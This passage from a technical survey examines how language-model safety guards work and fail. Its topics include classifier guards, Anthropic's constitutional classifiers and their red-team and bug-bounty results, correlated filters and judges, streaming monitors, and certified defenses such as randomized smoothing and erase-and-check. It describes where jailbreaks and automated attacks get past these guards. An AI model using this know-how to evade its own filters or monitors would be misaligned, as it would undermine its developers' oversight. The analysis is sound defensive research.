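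A guard can also do badly on material unlike its training data. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) used Llama Guard on conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies, and it caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe ones. A classifier fine-tuned on the same dataset it was tested on caught nearly all the unsafe examples in its test. The two tests used different datasets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

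One way to cover new categories and languages is to generate training data for them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted topics in plain English. A language model writes examples for each topic, and a program then translates, paraphrases and disguises them. Adding more kinds of transformation generally improved the detection of attacks. Developers can update the list quickly when they learn of a new danger, but they still have to think of the danger first. (Learning only from safe text, as *Trust the Typical* proposes, is an attempt to avoid this.)

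### When the filter and the judge are alike

Rando and colleagues warn that a defense whose filter resembles the model judging it can score almost perfectly without being effective. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 harmful replies, and the filter and the judge each detect 90 of them. If the filter and judge are the same model, the filter removes 90 replies and the judge labels the other 10 harmless, so the reported failure rate is 0% when the true rate is 10%. If their mistakes are independent, the judge detects about 9 of the remaining 10, and the reported rate is about 9%.

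According to Rando and colleagues, many judges also make the opposite error, counting any reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing harmful. People are not always a reliable standard either, since a non-expert may be unable to tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

Agreement between two models is still useful, though it doesn't measure accuracy. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 assess each of its own conversations right after replying. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is also a language model, and these figures don't count misuse that both miss. They also report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that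 other methods had missed, so the two evidently don't miss all the same misuse.

A false-positive rate of 1% is also high when misuse is rare. If the stronger classifier flags 1,000 out of a million conversations, self-assessment would flag 780 of those and 9,990 others, so only about 7% of its flags would match the stronger classifier's. This is acceptable for choosing which conversations a person should review first, but not for blocking replies automatically.

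### A label for unfinished text

Chatbots normally show each word as they write it, so a guard that waits for the end of a reply acts too late. But the guard's labels describe whole replies. The opening "Most dark moles are harmless" has no settled label, because the clinic's chatbot could continue with "so you can ignore yours" or "but one that is changing needs a doctor".

Sharma and colleagues therefore train their output classifier to predict how the text will end. If y is 1 when the complete output is harmful and 0 otherwise, the classifier estimates

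P(y = 1 | t₁, …, t_m)

after each token t_m. Training adds up the log loss at every position, always using the label of the complete text. If 30 of 100 training texts with the same opening turn out to be harmful, the loss at the end of that opening is lowest when the classifier predicts 0.3. Calibration then has a clear meaning again, as the accuracy of a forecast.

The product cannot take back a decision to stop, so a forecast is not quite suited to it. Sharma and colleagues therefore gradually replace the score at each position during training with the highest score so far. An early false alarm then adds to the loss at every later position, just as it would block all the text after it in use.

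Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe another problem with forecasts. Suppose two texts share a harmless opening and only one becomes harmful. The ordinary loss pushes the score toward 0.5 throughout the opening, although nothing in it is harmful. They instead give the loss at position t the weight

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ),

where zₜ is the classifier's raw score for harm, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ controls how uneven the weights are. Consider a harmful text with a score of −4 at one position in the opening and +4 at a later one. With τ = 1, the first position gets only 0.03% of the weight, so the low score there costs almost nothing. In a harmless text, a high score gets most of the weight, which makes a false alarm expensive.

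The resulting score detects harm that has already appeared and no longer predicts how the reply will end. This makes it better for deciding when to stop, but a low score partway through a reply does not give the probability that the whole reply will be safe.

### What Anthropic's classifiers achieved

Both teams work at Anthropic, and their classifiers have the narrow purpose of preventing detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The teams are most concerned with universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get past the safeguards on most questions in one of these fields.

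Sharma and colleagues first had people attack a prototype that used one classifier for prompts and another for outputs. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions. No report answered all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model. In the most successful reports, participants had mostly exploited the automatic grader, which gave high scores to answers that Sharma and colleagues considered much less useful than they looked. One report first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but only because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the output.

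The prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version, for chemical weapons only, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. It blocked over 95% of automated attack attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. But the human attackers had attacked the prototype, so the study does not show that the later version would withstand them equally well. Anthropic has since acknowledged that a bug bounty program on the first generation of classifiers found one universal jailbreak.

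The successor uses a classifier that reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it, instead of the reply alone. To save computation, a linear probe first screens every exchange. The probe is a very simple classifier that uses numbers the chatbot computed while writing the reply. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combined the scores from both.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got a system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

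| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Refusals in ordinary traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Classifier that reads the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The savings in computation are large and well established, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none if discoveries were independent. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without a probe, but they needed substantial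 effort and automated tools.

The probe helped partly because its mistakes differed from those of a separate classifier, whereas similar filters and judges can make the same mistakes. On a set of recorded attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a separate classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers.

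Developers can also train a classifier against an attack they already know. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks one such technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block techniques nobody has found yet.

### Fifty checks of one reply

A streaming guard checks each reply many times, and each check can raise a false alarm. Suppose it wrongly flags safe text in 1% of checks and checks each reply 50 times. The error rate per check does not determine the chance of at least one false alarm per reply, which also depends on how correlated the errors are. That chance is only 1% if a reply that fails one check fails them all, and 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%, if the checks are independent. It can be as high as 50 × 1% = 50%. Because successive checks read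 nearly the same text, the true rate is probably well below 39.5%.

For a limit of 1% per reply, the Bonferroni correction would allow only 0.02% per check, and it requires setting the maximum number of checks in advance.

Schirmer and colleagues count errors per reply from the start, so they don't need such a maximum. They record the lowest safety score that each safe calibration reply reaches, then use the usual conformal correction to choose one threshold for all positions. The guarantee again assumes that new replies are exchangeable with the calibration replies.

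In Schirmer and colleagues' tests on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations, this simple rule kept false alarms within the target. That does not guarantee that it catches many bad outputs, since a rule that never raises an alarm also meets the target. When they replaced the separate checking model with the chatbot's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to about 50% at a 30% false-alarm target. Choosing the threshold to limit missed detections instead increases false alarms.

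### Tests that stay valid at every step

Anytime-valid testing is another solution, and in its pure form it needs no limit on the number of checks. It uses an e-process, a running measure of evidence that is never negative. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) defines an e-process as having an expected value of at most 1 whenever one decides to stop, if the hypothesis under test is true. Here the hypothesis is that the reply is safe. If it is, Ville's inequality implies that the probability of the e-process ever reaching 1/α is at most α. Similarly, a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100.

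A ratio of probabilities has this property. After each check, the program calculates how probable the scores so far would be if the reply were unsafe, and divides that by how probable they would be if it were safe. Suppose each check gives a warning with probability 0.4 for unsafe replies and 0.1 for safe ones, independently. A warning multiplies the ratio by 4, and a check without one multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. For a safe reply, the average factor is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the ratio doesn't grow on average. With a 1% limit on false alarms, the guard stops the reply when the ratio reaches 100. If every check gives a warning, this happens at the fourth check.

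In this example, an unsafe reply would reach the threshold only after 15 to 19 checks on average, and by then the user would have read most of the earlier text.

The harder requirement is knowing how the scores of safe and unsafe replies behave over time, including how each score depends on earlier ones. This is easier in watermark detection, where a program looks for a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. Whoever chose the pattern can work out how unmarked text should score, but nobody can work out a guard model's scores this way. *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) uses the method for watermark detection, to stop reading as soon as the evidence is sufficient.

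Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, estimate the ratio from labeled examples, in their case complete runs by AI agents that succeeded or failed. At each step, a small classifier estimates from the scores so far the probability g that the run will succeed. If π is the share of successful runs in the calibration data, the estimated ratio is

((1 − g)/g) × (π/(1 − π)).

If 80% of runs succeed but g has fallen to 0.5 for this one, the ratio is 4. An estimated ratio may not be an exact e-process, so the threshold 1/α can let the false alarm rate exceed α. When Schirmer and colleagues monitored one model's mathematical solutions, false alarms exceeded targets of 5% and 10%.

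Sadhuka and colleagues therefore offer a version that sets the threshold using the highest ratio from each run in a separate set of successful runs. This restores the false-alarm guarantee, with a stated confidence, but the calibration runs must be independent draws from the distribution the guard will be used on. At 95% confidence, a 1% limit on false alarms requires at least 299 successful runs, and a 0.05% limit, the refusal rate of Anthropic's final system, requires at least 5,990. With fewer runs, the procedure sets an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm.

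It is unclear how much the added complexity helps. Sadhuka and colleagues found that their method caught more failures than simpler thresholds across six datasets and three agents, but Schirmer and colleagues found that a single threshold was competitive and raised alarms earlier.

### Replacing unsafe claims: C-SafeGen

A program can rewrite part of an unsafe reply instead of stopping it. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) proposes a method in which the chatbot writes until a period or line break becomes likely, and the program treats the new passage as one claim. A guard then reads the prompt and the reply so far. Unless the guard's score for "safe" exceeds its score for every unsafe category by a set margin, the program deletes the claim and has the chatbot write another. If the chatbot gets stuck, the program randomly alters the chatbot's stored internal state to produce different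 continuations.

Kang and colleagues define the risk of a reply as one minus the guard's probability that it is safe. They measure the average risk R over N calibration prompts and compute an upper bound r from

R ln(R/r) + (1 − R) ln((1 − R)/(1 − r)) = −ln(δ)/N,

where δ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. For an average risk of 5% on 200 prompts and δ = 0.05, this gives a bound of about 9.7%. A second formula, based on the binomial distribution, sometimes gives a lower bound, and the method uses whichever is lower. To certify several margins at once, it divides δ among them.

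The theorem is worded as a bound on the risk of a single reply, but the proof only bounds the average risk across replies. An average risk of 10% could mean that the guard gives one reply in ten a 100% probability of being unsafe and the rest 0%.

C-SafeGen had the lowest average risk of the six methods compared in tests with two Llama models and two sets of harmful requests under automated attack. The measured risks were generally close to their bounds. C-SafeGen took about 7 seconds per reply, compared with more than 40 for generating ten replies and choosing the safest. Storing the guard's computations for approved claims reduced C-SafeGen's time to under 5 seconds.

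Kang and colleagues also say that, without the random disturbances, C-SafeGen samples from the chatbot's original distribution restricted to replies that the guard approves. They assume that a reply with an unsafe opening stays unsafe, which rules out a chatbot that corrects itself. Even under this assumption, this is false in general. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to begin with claim A or claim B, both of which the guard approves. Every continuation of A is safe, but only 10% of the continuations of B are, so 9% of the chatbot's safe replies begin with B. C-SafeGen keeps the opening and replaces only the unsafe continuation, so half of its replies begin with B.

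This matters because guards make mistakes. If the guard misses 5% of harmful continuations, then out of every 100 continuations of B it approves 10 harmless ones and 4.5 harmful ones. About 31% of finished replies that begin with B are then harmful, which makes 16% of all replies harmful. Discarding the whole reply and starting again would reduce the overall share to 4%.

C-SafeGen's reported risk would not reveal these errors, because the same guard filters and grades the replies. In the main comparison, that guard was the larger ShieldGemma, which matched only 48% of the human labels in Pinneri and Louizos's test. The certificate therefore bounds the average risk the guard assigns to the replies, and a bound on actual harm would also need to account for the guard's errors. The certificate also applies only to prompts exchangeable with the calibration prompts, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge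 that new kinds of questions or attacks could invalidate it.

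## What can randomized smoothing certify about generated text?

Randomized smoothing is designed for an adversary who alters one particular prompt, a case that C-SafeGen's certificate does not cover. It takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an input, and the result of the vote provably stays the same under every change to the input up to a certain size, called the certified radius.

### Voting on noisy copies of a photograph

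Cohen and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every color value of a photograph. If the most frequent class gets a share p of the votes, and p is above one half, the certified radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, because 90% of a standard normal distribution lies below 1.28. If σ is 0.5 and "melanoma" gets 90% of the votes, the radius is 0.64, on a scale where each color value runs from 0 to 1. An adversary could use up that radius by changing 1,000 color values by 2% each.

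The proof uses the worst classifier that would still label 90% of the noisy copies "melanoma". Suppose the adversary moves the photograph a distance d. The worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to that move, and its share of votes for "melanoma" falls from p = 90% to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This is 61% at d = 0.5 and 50% at d = 0.64. Because the real classifier could be this one, nobody can prove a radius larger than 0.64 from the vote share alone.

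The true vote share is unknown, so the program uses a lower confidence bound. Even if all 100 copies get the same label, the 99.9% confidence lower bound is only 93.3%, which limits the radius to 0.75 when σ is 0.5. If 10,000 copies all get the same label, the limit rises to 1.60. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. To certify a radius of 3 on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed so much noise that ordinary accuracy fell to 44%, and they could certify only 12% of the answers.

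### Why the vote fails for text

A chatbot that receives 100 noisy copies of a question may write 100 different replies. If each distinct string counts as a class, each class gets one vote and none has a majority. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that smoothing is essentially useless in this form.

The noise is also a problem because a token such as "doctor" can't change slightly, the way a color value can go from 0.50 to 0.53. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) therefore describes Gaussian noise as ill-defined for tokens. A program can add the noise to the tokens' embeddings instead, but the radius then measures distance between vectors. According to *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), such certificates typically fail to cover the insertion, deletion or replacement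 of even one token.

### A judge that counts the votes

Seferis and colleagues fix the vote by adding a judge. In the simplest version, the judge labels each reply harmful or harmless, and the program counts the labels. In a more general version, the judge groups replies with the same meaning, as in semantic entropy, and the largest group wins.

Judges make mistakes, so the measured share of harmless replies, q, may differ from the true share, p. If the judge errs at rate e, it correctly accepts a share p(1 − e) of the replies and wrongly accepts a share (1 − p)e. Setting q equal to the sum and solving for p gives

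p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e).

With q = 0.9 and e = 0.05, the true share is 94.4%, and at σ = 0.5 the radius rises from 0.64 to 0.80. Seferis and colleagues also prove that if q is above one half and e is unknown but below one half, using q itself is safe because the correction can only raise it. If so, even a mediocre judge would never invalidate a certificate.

Both results assume that the judge is equally likely to misclassify a harmful reply and a harmless one. Suppose it recognizes every harmless reply but accepts 30% of the harmful ones. If 43 of 100 replies are harmless, it accepts those 43 and about 17 of the other 57, so the measured share is 60%. The method would then certify a harmless majority within a radius of 0.13, although most replies are harmful even before anyone alters the image. The judge's overall error rate is 17%, which is under the limit of one half. Putting 17% into the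 formula raises the estimated share from 60% to 65%, even further from the true 43%.

A sound correction needs two error rates. If the judge accepts a share a of harmful replies and rejects a share b of harmless ones, then the true harmless share is p = (q − a)/(1 − a − b), where q is the share the judge accepts. Rejecting harmless replies only lowers q, so (q − a)/(1 − a) is a safe lower bound on p. With a = 0.3, q must exceed 65% to prove a harmless majority. Anyone using this bound also has to measure a on replies to noisy inputs, which may be stranger than the texts developers usually use to test judges.

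Seferis and colleagues tested their method on LLaVA 1.6, a model that reads an image and a prompt. They used harmful prompts from earlier work in which an altered image had made a model comply. With 10,000 samples, the average radius was similar to those for image classifiers. With 100 samples, it was about half as large, but certification took 2.8 seconds on four processors, compared with 38 seconds for 1,000 samples. They could certify nothing for one of the four prompts they show in detail, because the model mostly gave harmful replies.

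These certificates cover changes to the image while the prompt stays fixed, so they don't cover an adversary who can edit the prompt. Seferis and colleagues leave how to add noise to text as an open problem.

### Masking, replacing and deleting tokens

Other researchers do add noise to text, usually when the model is a classifier. The simplest kind masks each token with probability β, replacing it with a blank. Suppose an adversary has replaced d tokens. If the noise masks all d of them, the altered text looks exactly like a masked copy of the original. This happens with probability βᵈ, so the attack can lower the vote share by at most 1 − βᵈ. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, give the resulting bound:

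vote share after the attack ≥ p − (1 − βᵈ).

Certifying a majority vote against several replaced tokens requires heavy masking. With p = 0.95 and β = 0.9, the bound is 54% for five replaced tokens and 48% for six, so the certified radius is five tokens. But the classifier then sees an average of two tokens in a 20-token question, and it would have to give the same answer 95% of the time from so little text.

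Filling the blanks with plausible words makes the copies easier to classify. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fills them with synonyms, groups the copies by meaning and counts votes only in the largest group. It then applies a bound of the same type to the remaining votes. That step is doubtful because the bound limits the change in the vote over all copies. If the largest group contains half of the copies, an attack that shifts 10% of all votes can shift 20% of the counted votes. The method still needs a finite list of labels.

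Masking covers only replacements, because it compares two texts position by position. Adding one word at the start of a 20-token message can change the token at every position. Deleting tokens at random avoids this problem, since two texts of different lengths can be reduced to the same shorter text. Huang and colleagues use deletion to certify text classifiers against any mix of insertions, deletions and replacements, up to a certain number of edits. Their method deletes a larger share of the tokens in longer texts, which can lose more and still be recognizable.

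In tests on reviews, spam and unreliable news, this increased the average certified radius by more than 50% over earlier methods, with 4,000 samples per certificate. Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts covered grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a 200-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000, that corresponds to only about five more edits, because each additional replacement multiplies the number of texts by roughly a million.

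*SmoothLLM* (2023) applies randomized smoothing to a chatbot. It randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt, has the chatbot answer each copy, and has a judge label the answers. It then returns an answer that has the majority label. If each copy has an 80% chance of disabling an attack, ten copies resist it with a probability of 99.4%. The proof behind such figures assumes that an added attack string always stops working once at least k of its characters have changed. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), this rarely holds in practice. The paper instead uses a probability based on how fragile attack strings have proved to be, which is more realistic but makes the guarantee depend on known attacks.

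### Checking every shortened prompt

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gets a certificate for text without noise, using a method called erase-and-check. The method protects a filter that labels prompts harmful or safe. Suppose the filter recognizes a harmful request, and an adversary adds up to 20 tokens at the end to disguise it. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. It blocks the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful. One of these versions is exactly the original request, so the prompt is blocked.

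The detection rate on disguised requests is therefore at least the filter's rate on the same requests without a disguise. Llama 2, used as the filter, detected 92% of 520 undisguised harmful requests, and a small classifier trained for the purpose detected 100% of 120. Kumar and colleagues didn't have to run any attacks to establish these figures.

The number of checks depends on where the adversary may add tokens. Guarding against 20 tokens added at the end takes 21 checks. If the adversary can insert one block anywhere in a prompt of n tokens, the number grows in proportion to n times the length of the block. If the added tokens can be scattered, the program has to check every combination, or about 18 million for six tokens in a 50-token prompt. In the experiments with the small classifier, the average time per prompt rose from 0.32 seconds for two scattered tokens to 28 seconds for six.

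More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. "How can I kill a wart?" is a harmless question, but a filter might flag the shortened version, "How can I kill a". When up to 20 tokens could be removed from the end, the Llama 2 version still accepted 97% of safe prompts. The small classifier accepted 98%, probably because Kumar and colleagues had included shortened safe prompts in its training data.

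Some false alarms follow from the guarantee. A receptionist might write, "Tell me how to forge a prescription, a patient asked today. How should I refuse?" The opening words are a harmful request and the rest makes the message harmless, but erase-and-check must block it if the filter recognizes the opening as harmful. The guarantee covers only prompts that contain the harmful request word for word. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request for future work.

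### Certificates from a knapsack problem

Chen and colleagues certify a smoothed detector against replaced tokens. The detector scores many noisy copies of a prompt from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and the program flags the prompt if the average score reaches a threshold. The certificate is a lower bound on this average after an adversary replaces d tokens.

The bound is the solution to a knapsack problem, in which one chooses items by weight and value. Each possible noisy copy is an item whose weight is its probability under the original prompt and whose value is its probability under the altered one. The worst-case detector flags copies in order, starting with those whose probability the attack reduces by the largest factor, until their total weight equals the average score on the original prompt. Their total value is then the lowest average score the attack could produce. For Gaussian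 noise, this calculation gives Cohen and colleagues' formula.

Suppose the noise masks 10% of the tokens, and the adversary replaces two. At least one of the two original tokens is visible in 99% of the masked copies, and none of those copies can occur after the attack. If the detector flagged 99.5% of copies before the attack, in the worst case these include the entire 99%, so the detector is guaranteed to flag only 0.5% of copies after the attack. If the adversary replaces three tokens, the guarantee is zero.

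For text, the ratio of value to weight takes only a limited number of values, so the radius has no simple formula like the one for images. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu et al., 2026) shows that Gaussian noise on an accompanying image smooths out the jumps between these values. This makes it possible to calculate how large a change to the image a safety filter tolerates after a given number of token changes. Separate certificates for text and image would not be enough, because an adversary could stay within both radii and still change the joint decision.

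Chen and colleagues tested detectors on 50 harmful requests, using a million noisy copies of each. With 10% of tokens randomly replaced, the average certified radius was 2.02 tokens for a detector based on GPT-4o and 1.54 for one based on Llama-3-8B. In a second test, which dealt with attacks near the end of a prompt, they appended 20 copies of a padding string and applied noise only after the tenth token. With 25% of those tokens replaced, the Llama detector had an average certified radius of 6.41 substitutions. The certificate covers only replacements within the padded region, so it does not guarantee robustness to any six added tokens.

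### The threshold behind these radii

All these results use a threshold of 0.000046, so the program flags a prompt if as few as 46 copies in a million look harmful. When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.1 in six representative cases, the average radius fell to zero. For masking, the reason is simple. Even if the detector flags every copy of the original prompt, the guarantee after d replacements is only βᵈ. With 10% masking, that is 0.1 for one token, 0.0001 for four and 0.00001 for five, so no detector could have a radius above four at the chosen threshold. The same calculation gives the limits in this table for the padded setting:

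| Share of tokens masked or replaced | Highest possible radius with masking | Average radius with masking | Average radius with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 3.87 | 3.72 |
| 25% | 7 | 6.57 | 6.41 |
| 50% | 14 | 12.35 | 11.47 |

The measured averages are just below the limits for masking, so the radius in this setting depends mostly on the noise level and the threshold. It is weak evidence of how well the detector captures a prompt's meaning. When the noise affects every token after the tenth, the certified radius is infinite because the detector receives nothing the adversary can change.

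A detector can legitimately use a low threshold if harmless prompts almost never trigger it. Delattre and colleagues also use thresholds far below one half for "unsafe" verdicts, and note that lower thresholds give larger radii but weaker confidence. For images, with σ = 0.5 and 90% of copies flagged, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 increases the radius from 0.64 to 1.80. Chen and colleagues chose their threshold using harmless prompts from a public benchmark, and caution that these prompts therefore don't give an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate.

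With such a low threshold, the detector also needs a lot of computation. If an attack reduces the rate to 46 flagged copies in a million, checking 1,000 copies has only a 4.5% chance of finding a flagged one. Raising that chance to 95% requires checking about 65,000 copies for every prompt.

### What a radius of two tokens means

The radius is small partly because just a few words can carry the harm in a request. Chen and colleagues estimated how many tokens an adversary could replace in each request with no chance of making it harmless. The average was 2.12, close to the GPT-4o detector's average radius of 2.02. Even a detector that classified requests perfectly by meaning could not have a larger average radius than 2.12, because its output would have to change when the request became harmless.

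The number of tokens changed is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, however. Suppose a patient of the clinic writes, "Show me Anna Berg's test results." Replacing the name with the patient's own changes only a few tokens but makes the request legitimate. Rewording it as "I'd like to see what the lab found for Anna Berg" changes the token at almost every position, but the request is still improper. The certificate covers about 480 billion ways of replacing two tokens in a 20-token prompt, most of them gibberish, and leaves out nearly all the ordinary ways of asking for the same thing. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own measure, edit distance, which they call a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

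This gap is serious because a certificate for the original wording doesn't protect against paraphrases, and in Angell and colleagues' tests an ordinary paraphrase could make a harmful reply far more likely. These certificates are more useful against automated attacks that keep the request intact and add or alter a few tokens around it. If an attack only adds tokens, erase-and-check gives a stronger guarantee with far fewer checks.

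Longer prompts allow larger radii, but only up to a limit. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, their estimate of how many tokens could safely change rose from 2.12 to 14.60. The average radius with 25% masking rose from 1.44 to 6.84, just below the limit of seven. Chen and colleagues suggest using noise that depends on each word's importance, or taking measurements on several reference prompts, but they don't yet have an efficient way to compute certificates for either.

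### Certifying a detector or certifying the reply

The certificates also differ in what they hold constant:

| Method | What stays the same | Changes it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Seferis and colleagues | The judge's majority verdict on replies | Small changes to an image |
| Huang and colleagues | A text classifier's label | A few inserted, deleted or replaced tokens |
| Kumar and colleagues | A filter's "harmful" verdict on a prompt | A limited number of added tokens |
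| Chen and colleagues | A smoothed detector's "harmful" verdict on a prompt | A few replaced tokens |

A certificate for a detector guarantees that the product will block certain prompts, but it doesn't cover what the chatbot writes when the detector misses a harmful request.

In principle, Chen and colleagues' method extends to replies. The chatbot answers noisy copies of the prompt, a judge labels the answers, and the certificate bounds the share that is safe. They concentrate on detectors because practical certificates for replies are hard to get. A detector can work if only a few copies are still flagged after the attack, but a chatbot should give a safe reply nearly every time. After one token is replaced, the certificate can guarantee that at most a share β of replies is safe, where β is the share of the prompt that is masked. Proving that 99% of replies remain safe would therefore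 require masking at least 99% of the prompt, which would leave the chatbot with almost no question to answer.

A majority vote lowers the requirement to just over 50% masking, but it certifies only that most replies are safe. If 60% of the replies to noisy prompts are safe, a user who receives one at random still has a 40% chance of getting a harmful one. The product could instead return only replies that the judge has approved, but then the vote adds little, because the judge could screen replies just as well without it. Safety then depends on the judge's mistakes, which smoothing the prompt does not bound.

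*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about systems that also read images. Researchers can certify individual components, such as the image encoder, but certifying the whole process through to the generated text remains difficult.

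## Can a guarantee cover every possible prompt?

Smoothing certificates for text cover only prompts within a few token changes of a given one. A guarantee for every prompt can't depend on what the user writes, so it has to limit what the model can write. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a limit for services with a narrow subject, such as a health chatbot that should not help anyone commit tax fraud.

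### A guide that never receives the prompt

Their method, VALID, uses two language models. A large general model L answers the prompt x. A small guide model G, trained from scratch on permitted text only, never receives the prompt. It computes G(y), the probability of the reply y as a piece of text on the permitted subject. The program returns a reply of N tokens only if

L(y | x) / G(y) ≤ 2^(kN),

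where the operator chooses the threshold k. Otherwise L writes another reply, and after T rejections the program declines to answer. (OOD detectors use the same kind of likelihood ratio.)

The guarantee is that, for every string y and every prompt x,

P(the program returns y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

On each try, L writes y with probability L(y | x). If this is more than 2^(kN) × G(y), the program always rejects y. Otherwise, the chance of returning y on that try is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). There are at most T tries, so the total chance of returning y is at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y). The prompt doesn't appear in this bound because G never receives it.

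Suppose L gives every token of a ten-token reply a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 if the reply is about medicine and 0.01 if it is about tax fraud, so the ratios are 2 and 10 per token. With k = 2, the limit is 4 per token, so the program accepts the medical reply and rejects the tax reply. With one try, the bound is (4 × 0.01)¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴, for the tax reply and about 10⁻⁷ for the medical reply. L writes the medical reply with a probability of only 10⁻¹⁰, so the bound does not restrict it.

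An adversary might find a prompt that makes L almost certain to write the tax reply. The ratio is then about 10²⁰, far above the limit of about 10⁶, so the program rejects the reply. To get the reply past this check, the adversary needs a prompt that gives it a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁴ under L.

The limit grows with the length of the reply because the ratio does. With a fixed limit, the program would reject every sufficiently long medical reply. With a growing limit, however, the bound shrinks with length only if the guide's typical token probability (the geometric mean) is below 2⁻ᵏ, which is 0.25 in the example. For text that the guide predicts more easily than that, the bound is above 1 for all but, at most, the shortest replies, and is therefore uninformative.

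### The cost in refusals

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. In the medical test, L was Llama-3-8B, and the guide had 184 million parameters. The guide learned from about 200,000 questions and answers in PubMedQA, a dataset about biomedical research. Answers to non-medical questions were the forbidden text.

When k was set so that the program rejected 10% of permitted replies, 95% of forbidden replies had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰ in all three tests. The certificate for a whole set of forbidden replies is weaker because it equals the highest bound in the set. In the medical test, lowering that bound to 10⁻⁵ meant rejecting 15% of permitted replies. Allowing five tries instead of one roughly halved the rejections over much of the range of thresholds, while making the bound only five times higher.

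The team also measured how much the certificate reduces accuracy. A PubMedQA question counted as correct only if L chose the right option and the program accepted the dataset's own written answer. The score was 73.4% without a certificate, 66.7% with a bound of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, so the stricter bound lost about a third of the correct answers. The test used the dataset's answers rather than L's own replies, so it only roughly indicates how often a real service would refuse.

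Using the guide alone would be safer but much less useful. On a toy task with strings of characters, a small model trained only on the permitted task wrote valid sequences 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the general model.

### A bound on one string is not a bound on all of them

Emde and colleagues recommend a certificate of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden reply a year. Such a service handles about 315 million requests a year, so the certificate limits any particular forbidden string to an average of 0.3 appearances a year.

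However, a limit on each string's probability does not limit the total. If a million forbidden strings each had a probability of 10⁻⁹, the service would write one of them every 100 seconds on average. With a billion such strings, the bound on the total reaches 1 and rules nothing out, and there are far more than a billion ways to word advice on tax fraud.

Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can add up the bounds for all forbidden strings, so they report the highest bound in a finite test set. The certificate covers every prompt, but only a sample of the forbidden replies. Anyone can compute the bound for a string outside the sample, and it may be higher.

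Summed over all forbidden strings of N tokens, the bound is 2^(kN) × T times the probability that the guide generates one of them. With k = 2 and N = 100, 2^(kN) is about 10⁶⁰, and no one could show that the guide's probability is small enough to offset it.

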